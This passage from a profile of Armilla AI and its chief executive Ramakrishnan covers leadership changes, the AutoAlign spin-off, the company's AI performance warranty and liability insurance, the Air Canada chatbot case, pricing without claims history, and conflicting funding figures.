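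Bengio gave a supportive quote as Mila's scientific director. Neither version of the announcement mentions that he was also an investor in Armilla. Armilla had advertised his investment eleven months earlier, but someone reading only the 2022 text would have thought the praise came from a disinterested scientist.

Bengio's documented role at Armilla is that of an investor who publicly endorsed the company. At the launch, he argued that independent validation of AI models needed as much attention and money as building them. Analytics India Magazine attributed his investment to his general views on AI ethics and didn't mention any work he had done for the company. Adamson referred at the launch to the expertise of Armilla's "team and advisors" but didn't name the advisers, and no source lists Bengio as an adviser, director or employee. Bengio co-founded Element AI, where Ramakrishnan was a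 vice-president, but the company had hundreds of staff and the two may not have worked together closely. There is no evidence that Bengio helped design Armilla's tests or checked their results.

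## Chief executive: from testing models to insuring them

Ramakrishnan took over from Adamson as chief executive in late 2023, apparently in two steps. On 28 September, Armilla (2023) announced its first insurance-backed product under a new name, Armilla Assurance, with Ramakrishnan as the venture's "co-founder and CEO". The same day, Armilla (2023) launched a security product under the name Armilla AI, with Hafiz as spokesman. When Adamson spoke at a Toronto literary festival two days later, TIFA's *Critical Conversations* (2023) still billed him as chief executive of Armilla AI, and as co-founder of Armilla Assurance.

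For a short time there seem to have been two chief executives, one for security and one for insurance. The Leadership in Insurance Podcast introduced Ramakrishnan on 2 October as head of Armilla Assurance. By 13 December he was also chief executive of Armilla AI, according to a Responsible AI Institute press release of that date, *RAI Institute Partners with Armilla AI to Scale Adoption* (2023). Festival biographies can be months old, so he may have taken that job before the end of September.

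The copy of the September announcement on Armilla's website leaves out the word "Assurance", which makes it look as if Ramakrishnan headed the whole company from the start (Armilla, 2023).

### Splitting off the security business

In April 2024 AutoAlign, the Armilla business that made software for testing and correcting generative AI, announced that it had become a separate company, with Adamson as interim chief executive and Hafiz as chief technology officer. AutoAlign said Adamson would stay involved with Armilla. Hemmadi later reported that Hafiz had left Armilla at the start of the year. A year after the split, b2match's *Global Innovation Summit 2025* (2025) listed Adamson as AutoAlign's chief executive, without the "interim".

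Adamson told VentureBeat that there was an "inherent conflict" in protecting AI systems and then insuring them. A company that sold both a filter to block a chatbot's bad answers and insurance against those answers would be tempted to rate its own filter above a rival's when setting premiums. Each claim it accepted would also be evidence that its filter had failed.

Armilla still evaluates the systems it insures, under a different arrangement that has its own conflict of interest. An insurer that inspects what it covers has a good reason to inspect honestly, because it pays for whatever the inspection misses, but Armilla doesn't pay the claims. Hemmadi (2025), in *Insurance firms want to cash in on the AI boom*, reported that Armilla takes a cut of the premiums, so it earns nothing from a system it turns down. It has also sold vendors a badge for products that pass its tests, and a vendor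 who pays for a test hopes to pass. Credit-rating agencies have the same problem with the companies whose bonds they rate.

The insurers are the main check on this conflict. They can withdraw if claims are too high, and contracts of this kind often tie part of the agent's pay to the profit on its policies, though Armilla hasn't published its terms. The conflict remains after the split, but it is probably weaker than the one Adamson described.

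### Ramakrishnan's case for insuring AI

In *Insurance for AI?*, Drabik interviewed Ramakrishnan in 2025 for the Casualty Actuarial Society, a professional body for people who calculate insurance prices. Ramakrishnan traced the idea to his work on AI systems for clients between 2017 and 2019. The clients objected that the systems made mistakes, and he wondered how a company could hand control to a machine that was flawed from the start. He still expected companies to automate much of their work. When he told friends in the insurance industry this, they replied that insurers would have to reassess the businesses they covered. AI might cause the same kinds of loss that businesses had suffered before, and the old pricing models would no longer fit.

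His example is an AI tool that adds a zero to a $10,000 insurance claim. A clerk might catch the error. But in a chain of automated systems, one might approve the payment, another might raise the customer's premium and a third might set money aside for similar claims, each working correctly on a wrong number. Ramakrishnan thought such a chain could ruin a small company that ran entirely on AI.

He also told Hemmadi that a chatbot can give dozens of shoppers the same wrong information about a returns policy before anyone notices, while human staff would be unlikely to all make the same mistake.

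Both arguments are good reasons to think AI errors can cost more than human ones, but weaker reasons to think insurance is the solution. A rule that sends any claim above $50,000 to a person would catch the extra zero at almost no cost, and insurance is only worth buying for the errors that get past such rules.

The company's own account is also slightly different. Armilla AI says it moved into insurance because its years of evaluations showed how AI fails in use and how rarely existing policies would pay. Ramakrishnan may have had the idea long before he acted on it. He didn't tell Drabik when the conversation with his friends took place.

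### The performance warranty

In 2023 Armilla joined the tenth group of startups at Lloyd's Lab, a ten-week programme in which insurance specialists help young companies develop new kinds of cover. According to Lloyd's, Armilla designed two products there, a warranty and a liability policy. The warranty went on sale first, in September 2023.

When a vendor wants to sell an AI product to a cautious buyer, Armilla tests the product and awards its badge if the result is good enough. Armilla said the testing took "just a few hours". If the product later misses its agreed targets, the insurers fund the refund of the licence fee.

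An early customer was BUDDI AI, whose software turns medical records into billing codes. The company promised hospitals that it would automatically code more than 70 percent of their patient charts each month, with 95 percent accuracy. For a hospital with 10,000 charts a month, that means more than 7,000 coded charts. If accuracy is measured by whole charts, 350 of every 7,000 coded charts could be wrong without breaking the promise.

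The refund does not depend on the harm done. A hospital that pays $200,000 for software and loses $2 million through wrong bills would get $200,000 back. The warranty is mainly a sales aid, and Armilla markets it as one. Its page *Protecting AI Solution Developers with Guaranteed Performance* tells vendors that the warranty helps them win over sceptical buyers. The page names Chaucer and Greenlight Re as backers, but not Swiss Re, the large reinsurer that was a partner at the launch.

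### The liability policy

The liability policy, which covers claims by outsiders, took longer. To sell it through Lloyd's, Armilla had to become a coverholder, which it did in 2024 after Chaucer sponsored its application. An earlier version of Armilla's Lloyd's page listed the company as "MGA (planned)".

Chaucer (2025) announced the policy on 22 April, and Armilla (2025) followed eight days later. The policy was for American companies but covered claims from anywhere in the world. Insurance Journal (2025) reported plans to offer it in Britain and the European Union, but Armilla's website still mentions brokers only in the United States and Canada. Hemmadi reported a limit of US$15 million for damages and expenses when customers sue or regulators investigate.

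The policy would pay for an AI's mistake only if the insurer judged that the AI had performed below initial expectations, according to *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025), a Financial Times article that Armilla reposted. Armilla's example was a chatbot that gave correct information 95 percent of the time at first and later only 85 percent.

This excluded many losses. A chatbot that gives 10,000 answers a month at 95 percent accuracy gives 500 wrong ones. If one of them leads to a lawsuit, the policy doesn't pay, because the chatbot has performed as expected. If accuracy falls to 85 percent, the chatbot gives 1,500 wrong answers and the policy can pay.

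The condition also raises a measurement problem. Checking 200 answers would be enough to tell 85 percent from 95, but telling 93 percent from 95 takes about a thousand, and the two sides could argue over which thousand to check. However, the condition does give Armilla a reason not to inflate its initial test results. A flattering result makes a system look safer than it is, but it also sets a higher standard, which makes a shortfall and a payment more likely.

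In January 2026, Armilla raised the limit to US$25 million per organisation (Armilla, 2026), and its website also lists a limit of US$5 million per model. The new policy also covers claims over harmful or defamatory output, wrong decisions by AI agents, leaks of private data without a hack, damage to other people's property and some breaches of AI regulations. The announcement lists hallucination, inaccuracies, drift "or measurable underperformance" as causes of loss. The "or" suggests that an ordinary mistake may now be enough for a claim. Armilla calls the policy "all risks", which in insurance normally means that it covers whatever it doesn't exclude, but the announcement doesn't list the exclusions.

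A month later Chaucer and Armilla launched Vanguard AI (Araullo, 2026, *Chaucer, Armilla bet big on standalone AI coverage*). The product combines Armilla's policy with Chaucer's insurance for cyberattacks and technology failures, under rules agreed beforehand on which policy covers which losses. Without such rules, if a client's AI agent leaked data during a hack, each insurer could argue that the other should pay.

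### Would it have paid for Air Canada's chatbot?

In February 2024, Ramakrishnan told BetaKit that Armilla's warranty would have covered the error made by Air Canada's chatbot if the airline had used a model with that warranty. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, describes the error. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that a passenger could apply within 90 days of the ticket date, even after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow.

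Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 for two flights that should have cost C$979.48. The tribunal awarded the difference, C$650.88, plus C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees, a total of C$812.02.

The warranty is a poor match for this loss. A product that promises 95 percent accuracy may get one answer in twenty wrong, so one wrong answer doesn't mean it missed its target. If the chatbot had missed a target, the airline would have received its licence fee, which could be far more than C$812 but would be unrelated to Moffatt's claim. There may not even have been a licence fee, because the tribunal noted that Air Canada gave no information about the nature of its chatbot. It could have been the airline's own, or a simple program that repeated prepared answers. The conversation took place some weeks before ChatGPT came out.

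A liability policy is the right kind of insurance here because Moffatt was a third party with a claim. Armilla was more careful when it used the example again in 2025, telling the Financial Times that the new policy would have covered the loss if the chatbot had performed worse than expected. The 2025 policy might not have paid if the chatbot had given the same wrong answer about bereavement fares since it went live, because its performance would never have fallen.

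| | Warranty | Liability policy, April 2025 | Liability policy, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must happen | The product misses an agreed target | An outsider claims, and the AI has performed below expectations | An outsider claims over a covered AI failure |
| What it pays | The licence fee | Damages and legal costs, up to US$15 million | Damages and legal costs, up to US$25 million |
| Air Canada's error | Probably nothing | Up to C$812.02, if performance had fallen | Up to C$812.02 |

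Even the last column is generous, because business policies usually make the client pay the first part of any loss, and that part is normally well above C$812. Insurance would have mattered only if many passengers had received the same answer, which is the kind of repeated error Ramakrishnan warned about. A thousand claims like Moffatt's would come to about C$650,000 in damages.

### Pricing without a history of claims

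Insurers usually base prices on years of records of what went wrong and what it cost. Ramakrishnan conceded to Hemmadi that "there's not much history" in AI. In *Insurtech Armilla says it can underwrite AI exposure* (Thaler, 2025), he said Armilla could instead examine the model itself and estimate how likely it was to fail. He said the company had tested hundreds of systems and could also estimate the resulting losses. Armilla's underwriters now combine a technical evaluation with the client's governance documents and a database of lawsuits, incidents and regulation.

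The first half of his answer is more convincing than the second. Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers a year and tests show that 5 percent are wrong, or 50,000 answers. If one in 10,000 of those errors leads to a claim, the insurer should expect five claims a year. If one in 100,000 does, it should expect one every two years. The right premium differs tenfold between the two cases, but testing the chatbot can't show which rate is correct, because the rate depends on how many people notice the error, lose money by it and sue. Lawsuit records will help eventually, but courts are still working out who is responsible when an AI system errs.

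Another difficulty is that all the clients may have losses at once. An insurer might have 100 clients, each with a 1 percent chance of a $1 million loss in a given year, so it expects to pay $1 million a year. If the losses are independent, the chance of five or more in one year is about a third of one percent. If the clients all use the same AI model, and the only risk is a 1 percent chance that a bad update breaks it for everyone, the expected cost is the same, but the insurer would have to pay $100 million if that happened. A limit per client doesn't solve this. Baiju Devani, then Armilla's chief technology officer, told Araullo that AI would eventually cause such an event.

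The pricing can't yet be judged from public results, because neither Armilla nor its insurers seem to have published the premiums they collect, the number of policies they have sold or any claims they have paid. Ramakrishnan declined to give revenue figures in October 2024, and in May 2025 he described business since the launch as brisk. Deloitte's forecast, quoted by Hemmadi, put premiums for all AI insurance at US$80 million in 2025 and US$4.77 billion in 2032, which would require growth of nearly 80 percent a year. The forecast doesn't estimate Armilla's share.

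### How much money Armilla has raised

Armilla closed a seed round in December 2023, led by Mistral Venture Partners. Chaucer and Greenlight Re also took part, so two of the companies insuring its products own part of it. Armilla (2024) announced the amount in February as "$4.5M" without naming the currency. BetaKit reported it in US dollars, equivalent to C$6 million. *Armilla AI C$4.5 million seeding funding*, a note from the law firm Torys, gives it in Canadian dollars, which would be about US$3.3 million.

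BetaKit's US-dollar figure is more likely to be right. Ramakrishnan put the total raised at about US$5.5 million in October 2024, and the database PitchBook listed US$5.48 million the following May. Adding the $1.5 million from 2021 gives roughly US$5.7 to 6 million if the later figure is in US dollars, and less than US$5 million if it is in Canadian dollars. BetaKit's total of US$7 million is not close to either sum, and may be a Canadian-dollar figure labelled as US dollars by mistake.

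VCBacked's *Armilla AI — Funding & Investors* (2026), a later database entry, lists a much larger sum, US$25 million raised in January 2026. That figure is almost certainly the policy limit. Armilla's announcement that month had a headline saying it had raised its coverage to $25 million, and it mentions no funding. FinTech Global's *Armilla AI raises $25m to expand AI liability coverage* (2026) reported the news as an investment, with the same quotation from Ramakrishnan and the same list of covered risks. VCBacked also gives US$25 million as the total Armilla has ever raised, which would leave nothing for the earlier rounds.

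### Ramakrishnan's company now

The Lawrence National Centre for Policy and Management's *Virtually Guaranteed by Armilla AI* (2025) introduces a teaching case from Ramakrishnan's old business school. Students must decide whether he should concentrate on the "proven" business of evaluating AI, invest in the emerging business of insuring it, or do both. The company has since chosen insurance. Its website describes "One focus: AI liability", although it still offers the warranty, and evaluation has become mostly a step in selling a policy.

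Armilla has more competition in AI insurance than its marketing suggests. Munich Re has sold AI insurance since 2018. In November 2026 the American insurer Cowbell launched a policy for small businesses that use AI agents. According to Bacudo (2026), in *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*, the policy covers the client's own losses as well as claims by others, which makes it broader in that respect than Armilla's. But many other insurers are excluding AI from their policies, and each one that does gives Armilla another group of possible clients. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposed four government measures to help an AI insurance market develop.

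Chaucer, Axis Capital and Convex now back Armilla's liability policies. The company was still small when it began selling the policies. It had 13 full-time employees in February 2024 and Ramakrishnan expected to add about five, but it had 12 in May 2025.

Ramakrishnan remains chief executive and is the only one of the three founders on the current leadership page. The page also lists Philip Dawson (distribution), Geoff MacGregor (strategy and operations), Andrew Correll (underwriting) and Alec Eyre (product and technology). Devani, who came from TD Bank in October 2024 to replace Hafiz, is no longer listed. Araullo called Devani a co-founder as recently as February 2026, though he joined four years after the company began.
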